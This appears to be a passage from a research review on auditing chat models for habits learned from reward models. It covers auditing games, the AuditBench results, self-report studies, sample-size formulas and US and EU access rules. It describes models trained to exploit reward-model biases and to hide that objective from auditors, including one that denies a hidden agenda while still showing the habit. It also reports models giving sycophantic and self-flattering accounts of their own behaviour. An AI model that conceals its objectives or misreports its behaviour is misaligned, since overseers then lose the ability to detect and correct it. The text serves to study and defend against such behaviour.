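In the invented case, the company traces the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. Nautiyal's results suggest that such confidence would be optimistic for habits learned through reinforcement learning. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves say that these methods provide indications, not automatic proof.

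They also point out that training data and records, which last longest and often reveal the most about where a behaviour came from, usually stay with the developer. Outsiders may soon lose access to what they can observe, because a company can update or withdraw a model without notice. OpenAI began replacing its flattering version of GPT-4o only three days after completing its release, and had changed the original system prompt even sooner. An auditor who hadn't saved the model's answers by then would have had little left to study.

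## How do auditors fare in blinded tests where the hidden preferences are known?

In the best-known blinded test, auditors who saw only a model's outputs found a few of its planted habits but not the objective behind them. In such tests, called auditing games, one team gives a model a hidden property, and people who don't know what it is try to find it. The team that trained the model can then check the auditors' conclusions, whereas with a commercial model, usually only the company can check an outsider's, as with OpenAI's goblins.

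### A model trained to exploit reward models

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, built their game around reward models. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic chat model, on invented documents about an Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 biases in the industry's reward models. According to these documents, reward models:

- give recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong there
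- prefer Python variable names in camelCase, although snake_case is standard
- prefer numbers with a decimal place, as in "August has 31.0 days"
- penalise health advice that tells the user to see a doctor

The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases, first with examples and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded it for exploiting each one. They never rewarded the other five, but the model began to exploit those too. They concluded that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it predicts reward models will score highly. They also trained it not to disclose this objective.

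Four teams then investigated the model, which had an odd habit of adding a rhyme about the task after writing a requested poem. To succeed, a team had to explain that the model did this to exploit reward-model biases, and had to list more than 90% of the biases.

| Team | Access | What led to the objective | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | An internal feature linked to reward-model biases | 1.5 |
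| 2 | Weights and training data | Internal features, plus replies that the team had started for the model | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Replies that the team had started for the model, plus keyword searches of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Outputs only | Nothing (the team never found it) | Over 70 |

Access to the training data seems to have made the biggest difference. Team 3 had the weights but never used them. Its members noticed that some replies mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, then searched the data and found the invented documents. Team 1 found the documents through the model's internal state, but the researchers later showed that an ordinary text search for the phrase Team 1 had used would also have found them.

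A real audit would probably be harder, because real training data may never state a model's objective. Even with the same full access as Teams 1 and 2, a colleague who tried an early version of this game failed after nine hours. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools solved the game in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%.

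Team 4 identified less than 15% of the habits, which is at most seven of the 52. It was also the only team from outside Anthropic, and four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of experience. But the list of habits shows why they are hard to find from outputs alone. Fifteen appear only in code in a particular programming language, and nine only in replies in a particular human language, such as Korean or Hindi. An auditor who chatted in English and never asked for code could have found at most 28. Twelve of the 52 are omissions, such as leaving out semicolons in JavaScript or advice to stretch before exercise, which are easy to overlook.

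### Habits that outlast the explanation

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and released the resulting model. They measured ten of the biases, with 100 prompts for each. After they trained the model not to disclose its objective, it still exploited the biases at about the same rate, but an automated questioner that had previously got it to mention reward-model biases now almost never succeeded.

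In the original game, Marks and colleagues also tried two less direct ways of asking. When they had the model write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2% of the samples revealed information about reward-model biases. When they had it continue a third-person description of the assistant, 11.4% did. On the Llama model, both methods revealed almost nothing after the concealment training.

The replication's test conversations show that a model can keep a habit without disclosing the reason for it. In one, the assistant is asked about its hidden goal and replies that it has no hidden agenda, but in the same reply it writes that July has 31.0 days. In another, a user asks why the assistant gave a probability both as a percentage and as odds. Before the concealment training, the model blamed a bias in reward models. Afterwards, it said that it simply found the format helpful.

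An auditor who relied on the second answer would have been misled, but one who counted how often the model gave odds would still have found the habit. Even when a model no longer explains a habit correctly, an auditor can find it by reading the model's ordinary answers, unless the model behaves differently when it is being tested.

The researchers who measured these habits, however, knew what to look for. They gave the model obvious opportunities to show them, such as asking for a hummus recipe to see whether it would add chocolate. An auditor without the list of habits would have to think of those prompts.

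### Would a full list of habits have been enough?

Even a complete list of the 52 habits would not have established the model's objective because, as Marks and colleagues point out, another model could have the same habits for a different reason. Team 4 couldn't rule out that the developers had trained each habit directly. Access to the training data would have helped rule this out, because the data contained no examples of some of the habits.

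The researchers had a test that can separate these explanations using only prompts. They gave the model several news articles, one of which reported a new reward-model bias, such as a preference for code blocks, and then asked about a different article. A model that pursues high reward should start adding code blocks, while one that has only learned fixed habits should not change its behavior. For comparison, other versions of the article attributed a preference to people, such as mathematicians or academic reviewers.

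On Haiku, the extra effect of attributing the preference to reward models grew by 11 percentage points over training. On Llama, Sheshadri and colleagues found only a small increase, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. An outsider could run this test on a closed model, but would first have to suspect a particular objective.

The five unrewarded biases cause a more basic problem for anyone trying to infer the reward. The table shows how often the model exploited a bias when it could.

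| Biases | Original Haiku | After all training | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 that the reward favoured | 23% | 37% | 14 points |
| 5 that the reward ignored | 17% | 45% | 28 points |

An auditor who compared the final model with the original would have concluded that the reward most strongly favoured habits that actually had no effect on it, such as using colour words in Spanish answers. The exact ratio means little because the averages cover different habits, but the researchers got similar results with the two other sets of five they tried.

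The unrewarded habits grew because the model was trained on invented documents that described them as favoured by reward models. Versions trained without these documents exploited the biases much less. Commercial models can also learn from published papers about reward-model biases, so in principle they could pick up habits that their own reward never favoured. Nobody has shown how often this happens.

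### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Four human teams are too few to show which auditing tools work best, so in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent that can repeat the same audit many times. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, with four models for each of 14 behaviours, trained in different ways. The behaviours include flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers also trained every model not to disclose its behaviour.

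The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then submits ten guesses. It succeeds if a language-model judge decides that at least one is right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. In every case below, it could also use ordinary chat.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A helper writes many passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
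| A helper sets up many conversations in which the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper writes many openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Changes to the model's internal state meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. Their advantage came from the helper, a second language model that wrote a wide range of inputs. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent didn't use them well. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could give the model plain text to continue, it never did.

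Tools that read or change the model's internals did worse than the best black-box tools. On the models that were easiest to audit, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with more robust concealment training, these tools did slightly worse on average than ordinary chat.

These results are less encouraging for someone auditing a reward than the 58% figure suggests. Half of the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the plain-text tool did best on those, succeeding 83–87% of the time. Training with a reward model doesn't put such documents in the policy's training data. The other half had learned from example conversations, which is somewhat closer to how a chat model picks up habits. Among these, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the models with the more robust concealment training.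 An auditor also can't use any of the three best techniques through an ordinary chat window, so 35.5% is the more relevant figure for outputs-only access.

The success rate also depends heavily on the behaviour. Auditors using ordinary chat reliably found flattery, which appears in normal answers. They found deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64 runs, probably because the model can't show it until a user makes a mistake. Using Petri's longer conversations raised that to 41 of 64.

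The scoring is lenient because nine wrong guesses carry no penalty, whereas false claims would matter in a real audit. An agent that put flattery on every list would get credit for finding it in all four flattering models.

Finding evidence of a habit was also easier than describing it correctly. One habit was to grow more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

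Some planted behaviours may also be too weak for a fair test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller Qwen models released with AuditBench. Only seven showed their planted behaviour in more than half of their answers to suitable prompts and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. This doesn't directly undermine the success rates above, which come from the Llama versions.

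### Planted habits and natural ones

A more general objection to auditing games is that planted habits may not resemble the ones ordinary training produces. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this for tools that read a model's internals. An AI agent looked for unexpected behaviour in answers to real users' prompts and investigated it by editing the prompts.

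For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that picks a random number, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 answers. The original names had apparently misled the model.

The researchers then tested whether three tools that read a model's internals could help another AI model predict which edits would change the behaviour. None did, although all three had been useful in earlier auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a planted habit often shows up inside the model as a concept unrelated to the prompt, which makes it stand out. But something in the prompt itself usually causes natural behaviour, and the tools rarely revealed that connection.

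This weakens the case for reading a model's internals more than the case for reading its outputs. The prompt edits themselves require only outputs, and a full investigation costs about $1–2, so outsiders can use this method on a closed model. However, the method identifies what in a prompt triggers a behaviour, not what in training caused it.

The study didn't test whether natural habits are harder to find from outputs than deliberately introduced ones. Some other evidence suggests they are, since methods for comparing two models' outputs were less accurate on an ordinary Gemini update than on deliberately altered models. AuditBench also warns that its narrowly trained models may be easier to audit than models whose habits developed more gradually.

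### Asking the model what its training favoured

An auditor can also ask a chat model what its reward favoured. The model has no record of its reward scores, so a correct answer would have to come from text about its training or from some ability to report what training changed.

The auditing game shows how the first source can mislead. Before the concealment training, when the researchers asked the model why it sometimes used camelCase, it mentioned reward-model biases in 23% of its answers. Even the final model would list all 52 biases when asked directly about the Oxford study. But it had learned that list from the invented documents, and its own reward favoured only 47 of them. Similarly, a commercial model that says its reward favoured long answers may be repeating what researchers have written about reward models in general.

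The best evidence for the second source comes from a 2025 study by Plunkett and colleagues, which *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews. They trained two models to make choices using random weights for different attributes, then asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that actually determined the choices. The models couldn't have guessed these weights from common sense, because untrained models' answers barely correlated with them.

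The correlations rose to about 0.75 after further training on examples of accurate self-reports. The models also got better at reporting preferences they had before the experiment. Even so, the original training may have given them a stored fact about their preferences, which they then repeated without examining how they made decisions. An accurate report would be useful to an auditor whatever its source, but the auditor wouldn't know whether models trained on a reward report their preferences as accurately.

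The stage of training may matter too. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that accurate self-reports appeared much later in training than the behaviour they described, and then improved sharply. So a model can have a preference well before it can report it accurately.

Self-reports do much worse on ordinary behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour on nine tests of sycophancy, demographic bias, lying under pressure and other problems. They used nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning. The average correlation between predicted and measured behaviour was 0.04. Frontier models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 did no better.

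The sycophancy test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer after the user objected, for questions on different subjects. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never do this on any subject. Across all the models, the measured rates had a correlation of 0.03 with self-reports and 0.67 with the average behaviour of other models. An auditor would therefore learn more about where a model gives in to users by testing other models than by asking the model itself.

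The answers were also flattering. Models gave rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower when asked about themselves than when asked about capable AI agents in general. Karvonen and colleagues likewise found no sign that models have special knowledge of their own behaviour. A model trained to predict how edits to a prompt would change its own answers did no better than a different model trained on the same data.

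Auditors with a model's weights can train it to describe its own behaviour better. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small add-on using models with known planted behaviours, then attached it to the Llama version of the reward-exploiting model. Across 100 general questions, the model described 16 of its 52 habits, compared with two without the add-on. But as with Team 4, finding some of the habits didn't reveal the objective, and the model never said that it was trying to get high scores from reward models.

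The add-on also works less well for habits that were already in the model used to train it. In two such cases, the share of answers reporting the habit fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. This is a problem for auditing a finished chat model, whose habits are already there when the auditor starts.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, object that studies like this one cover only behaviour that researchers planted on purpose. They collected 213 publicly available fine-tuned models, measured how each one's safety had changed from its original version, and trained add-ons to describe those changes. The add-ons worked to some extent on new models and new kinds of safety problem, so the approach isn't limited to planted habits. It requires the weights, and the researchers needed the original models to measure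 the changes.

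## What can an outside auditor claim today, and what access would allow more?

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can make well-supported claims about how the model behaves, how it differs from another model, and which prompt details change its answers. Claims about the reward model need more access, which the US state laws on frontier AI don't clearly provide.

### An audit that uses only outputs

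Suppose an auditor wants to know how a company's new chat model differs from its previous one, and suspects that the new one gives in more often to users who are wrong. A workable audit has eight steps:

1. Choose the comparison models. The previous release is usually the closest an outsider can get to the reference policy. A competitor's model and an open base model help to show whether a habit is peculiar to this company.
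2. Fix the prompts before reading any answers. Most should come from real conversations. The rest should target suspected weaknesses, for example with factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer.
3. Collect answers from every model over the same few days, in random order, and without a system prompt if the provider allows that.
4. Split the prompts at random into two halves, keeping different versions of the same question together. Search the first half for differences, by reading or with a language model.
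5. Write down each hypothesis, its direction and how to test it. Then test the list on the second half, using a judge that doesn't know which model wrote which answer.
6. For each difference that holds up, change one feature of the prompt at a time. For example, remove the user's opinion, or attribute it to somebody else, and see whether the answer changes.
7. Check whether the length or content of the answers explains the difference.
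8. Correct for the number of tests, including those in steps 6 and 7, and word the finding no more strongly than the evidence allows.

The provider's terms may restrict the automated querying in step 3, and if the provider suspends the account partway through, the auditor will have an incomplete dataset. The auditor should read the terms for the particular product first.

The company may also change the model during the audit, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that outsiders still cannot confirm which version they are examining. In their process, outsiders save the full transcripts, the timestamps and the version name that the interface shows. An auditor can also repeat a small fixed set of prompts every day, because a sudden shift in the answers suggests the model has changed.

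The judge in step 5 makes mistakes too. Kempf and colleagues consider it essential to check important findings by hand. They also warn that nobody has tested output-comparison methods like theirs thoroughly enough to justify using them alone for a rigorous safety audit.

Controlling for length in step 7 can hide part of the change. If the new model adds a paragraph of praise to its answers, the praise makes them longer, so comparing only answers of equal length would remove some of the difference. It is safer to report the difference both with and without the control, and to repeat the test with a prompt that asks both models for about 100 words. To control for content, the auditor can compare correct answers with correct answers and wrong ones with wrong ones, though an unmeasured feature could still explain the result.

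### How many answers it takes

The number of answers an auditor needs depends mostly on how common the habit is and how much it differs between the models. A usual target is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. If a habit appears in a share p₁ of one model's answers and p₂ of the other's, the number needed from each model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

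The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For rates of 5% and 7%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1126 / 0.0004, or about 2,200 answers. All the rates in the table are illustrative.

| Test | Rates | Answers from each model |
|---|---|---|
| Common habit, one test | 5% and 7% | 2,200 |
| Common habit, 100 tests | 5% and 7% | 5,300 |
| Common habit, one test, imperfect judge | 5% and 7% | 4,900 |
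| Rare word, one test | 0.01% and 0.0275% | 96,000 |
| Rare word, 10,000 words tested | 0.01% and 0.0275% | 360,000 |
| Same word where it is 100 times as common, one test | 1% and 2.75% | 940 |

An auditor who tests 100 hypotheses at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms even if the two models are identical. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 100, which raises the 1.96 in the formula to 3.48 and the number of answers needed to about 5,300. These answers must all come from the second half of the prompts, so splitting the prompts evenly doubles the total.

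The imperfect judge in the table catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other answers. If the true rates were 5% and 7%, it would flag about 9.3% and 11% of answers. This gap is smaller and the background noise is higher, so the auditor needs more than twice as many answers as with a perfect judge.

The rare word rises by 175%, the same proportion as "goblin" did in ChatGPT, but the starting rate of 0.01% is invented. With 96,000 answers from each model, the word would appear in about 10 of the older model's answers and 26 of the newer one's. That is enough to detect the rise if the auditor already suspects the word. An auditor who checks 10,000 words for increases would need about 360,000 answers. In a setting where the word is 100 times as common, 940 answers would be enough to detect the same proportional rise, so a good guess about where to look can help far more than a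 bigger budget.

Changing the prompt in step 6 also takes more answers. To show that a user's opinion affects the new model more than the old one, the auditor has to compare four rates, two for each model, with and without the opinion in the prompt. If three of them are 5% and the fourth is 7%, the auditor needs about 4,100 answers for each rate, or more than 16,000 in all.

These calculations assume that every answer comes from a different prompt. An auditor who collects 2,200 answers by sampling ten from each of 220 prompts usually learns less about prompts in general, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other.

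Small audits can still find large changes. Fewer than 100 answers from each model would probably have revealed the Gemini preview's increase in tables, from 0.7% to 13.9%. But with the 500 test prompts that Kempf and colleagues used, a habit that appears in 5% of one model's answers would have to appear in nearly 10% of the other's for an auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, even if the auditor ran only one test.

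### Wording the finding

Each kind of evidence supports a different claim. In the example of the model that gives in to mistaken users, an auditor could word the findings like this:

| Evidence | Defensible wording |
|---|---|
| Answers from the new model only | "The model accepted the user's mistake in 7% of these conversations." |
| A difference that held up on the second half of the prompts | "The new model accepts users' mistakes more often than the old one on prompts like these." |
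| The difference appears only when the user states an opinion | "Stating a wrong opinion sways the new model more than the old one." |
| The pattern also remains after controls for length and content | "Longer answers don't explain the change. A reward that favoured agreement is one possible cause." |

Outputs alone don't support the claim that the reward model favours agreement, because the trained model's answers could have other causes, and collecting more answers doesn't rule those out.

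When an auditor finds no difference between the models, the report should also give the smallest difference that the test was likely to catch. With 500 answers from each model, an auditor would miss a rise from 5% to 7% nearly three times in four.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, by Cen and Alur, compares this choice to a legal presumption. In a hypothesis test, as in court, the burden of proof is on whoever disputes the starting assumption. If an audit presumes that the new model is no worse, a small sample favours the company. If the company must instead show that the rate has risen by less than 2 points, an unchanged model would fail the test more than half the time with 500 answers per model. Regulators should settle the presumption before anyone collects data, because otherwise each side will argue for the one that suits its result.

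### What more access would add

Token probabilities would help most with rare behaviour. An auditor who can only sample needs tens of thousands of answers to estimate a one-in-10,000 chance, but one who can get probabilities for chosen text can find the chance of a word at a given point with a single query. To estimate what the reward favoured, the auditor would still need the same probabilities from the reference policy.

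The main risk to a developer in sharing probabilities is that they make its model easier to copy. A rival can train a student model to match them, as DeepSeek did when it combined its own specialist models, and a full set of probabilities carries more information than one sampled word. Casper and colleagues note that the danger depends on what the developer shares. A small subset of a model's weights probably reveals little, but some combinations of weights and internal activity could let someone reconstruct the model. They suggest letting a developer object to a particular request and have someone else decide.

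Samples from the reference policy would remove the biggest source of doubt in an outputs-only audit, because the auditor could subtract the tendencies the model already had. They would also make inverse reinforcement learning practical, but neither subtraction nor inverse reinforcement learning would separate the effects of different graders.

An early version may also answer dangerous requests that later training taught the model to refuse, so the developer has good reason not to release it widely. The developer could instead run the auditor's prompts and send back the answers, but the auditor would then have to trust that the developer had used the right version.

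An auditor who could query the reward model could test it directly with counterfactual pairs, including for features that the policy never produces. For example, triple spaces raise Skywork-V2-8B's score by 0.41 on average. If the effect has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, an auditor would need about 50 pairs to detect it with 80% power, or about 110 after correcting for 100 tests. With many more queries, the auditor could use a search like OpenAI's ARGO to describe much of the reward model as a written rubric.

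The auditor also needs the policy's outputs to find out whether it learned these preferences. Where developers use many graders, the auditor has to know which grader scored which prompts.

Lambert called for such access on Interconnects in 2023. He suggested that companies might fear it would make their models easy for rivals to reproduce, but he thought reward models carried less intellectual property risk than base models, since people were already training other models on the outputs of GPT-4 and Claude.

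The fear has some basis, because testing 100 features with 110 pairs each takes about 22,000 scores, and a rival could use that many to train a rough imitation of the reward model. Beigi and colleagues trained one without any scores. But an auditor doesn't need the individual scores. The company could return only the average change in score for each feature and its margin of error, which would be much less useful to a rival.

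Training records could show where a habit began, as they did with the goblin habit in OpenAI's models. Such records aren't always conclusive, so the auditor might also ask the company to retrain a smaller model without the suspected reward.

This access requires the developer to give up the most secrecy. Cen and Alur call the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product, and the records may also contain users' private conversations.

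To limit leaks, Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the developer's premises, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Auditors could also write their tests on mock versions of the model and data, and the developer could then run the tests on the real ones. Casper and colleagues argue that a company's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rivals regularly try to hire them.

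### Is it enough to judge conduct?

A regulator could reasonably decide that it doesn't need to know what a reward model favours. If a chat model agrees with users' dangerous mistakes, the harm is the same whether the cause was a reward, a set of examples or a system prompt. Similarly, New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires an independent audit of how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, and the required calculations don't depend on why the tool selects them.

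Cen and Alur argue more broadly that any audit needs at least black-box access. Outputs come from the system being audited, while training data and procedures are only indirect evidence, because the same ones can produce models that behave differently. A regulator can also run the same test on every company's model and repeat it after each update, without learning how each model works inside. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car, which shows how the car performs without anyone inspecting every component.

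The mismatch between reward models and the policies trained on them partly supports this view, because a regulator who inspected the reward model but not the outputs could easily reject a well-behaved product or approve a bad one.

Regulators may need deeper access because they also need to know what a model will do next and whether a repair has worked. Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can reveal failures but can't guarantee that there are none. Developers who know the tests can also change a model's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. When Google lobbied the European Union in 2021, it said there would always be better ways, such as auditing inputs and outputs, to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

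They use sycophancy to show what internal access could add. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit liberal or conservative users. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal state which kind of user it was talking to, the model would be very unlikely to adapt to the user's politics. That would be stronger reassurance than a set of unbiased answers. But a capable model probably represents something this obvious whether or not it panders, so the test would rarely provide that reassurance.

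Cen and Alur give a good example of why causes matter. Around 2017, one objective in Facebook's News Feed gave five times as much weight to emotional reactions as to likes. The company's data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur think that an earlier audit of the objectives might have led the company to reconsider them. They also accept that an auditor can't learn a developer's intentions from a black-box audit, and those intentions often matter in US law.

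Cen and Alur call black-box access necessary but not always sufficient, and Casper and colleagues want access to increase with the level of scrutiny an audit requires. The two sides disagree mainly over what access to demand by default.

Outputs are the best evidence of whether a product flatters its users today, and reward scores would add little. Reward scores matter more when a company says it has fixed the cause. The company may have removed a reward for flattery or only added a line to the system prompt, and the outputs could look the same either way for a while. If it kept the reward, the flattery could return in the next model. An auditor could check the claim without full access by writing a few hundred counterfactual pairs and asking for the average score differences before and after the fix, along with outputs from a policy trained on the corrected reward.

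### What current rules grant

California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including their approach to using third parties to assess those risks. They must also publish a transparency report for each new model that summarises how far outside evaluators were involved. These publishing duties don't entitle an auditor to see a reward model or an earlier version.

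New York's RAISE Act imposes very similar duties from January 2027. Its section on *Transparency requirements* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires a detailed description of the developer's use of third parties, but gives those third parties no right of access. The bill that set out the current version, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), lets the responsible state office consider further reporting or publication requirements. The office could perhaps use this power to ask for more information about training, but a report from the company would not let an auditor test its reward model.

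The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, and the chapter's drafters expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies that sign must bring in independent external evaluators unless they can show that their model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or they can't find a qualified evaluator, according to the article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

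The companies must also run lighter tests at chosen points throughout a model's life, which can include stages of development, so they may have results for the earlier versions an outside auditor would most like to compare. But the code is about systemic risk, so an auditor interested in ordinary flattery can't rely on it for access to a reward model. During drafting, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that "non-restrictive" access for external evaluators would go far beyond existing norms.

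Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois auditors get "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes under the Act. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.

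The audit provisions mention neither reward models nor earlier checkpoints. An auditor could argue that access to one of these was reasonably necessary, but the auditor's job is to check whether the company has complied with the Act's rules on its risk framework and related reports. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through weapons assistance, serious autonomous crimes or loss of control. A reward that encouraged a model to evade oversight might count as such a risk, but one that favored flattery or bulleted lists almost certainly wouldn't.

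The right of access is also limited to the auditor the company hires. Journalists and academics get only the published report, which may be redacted. That report must describe the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, so outsiders may learn whether the auditor asked to see a reward model.
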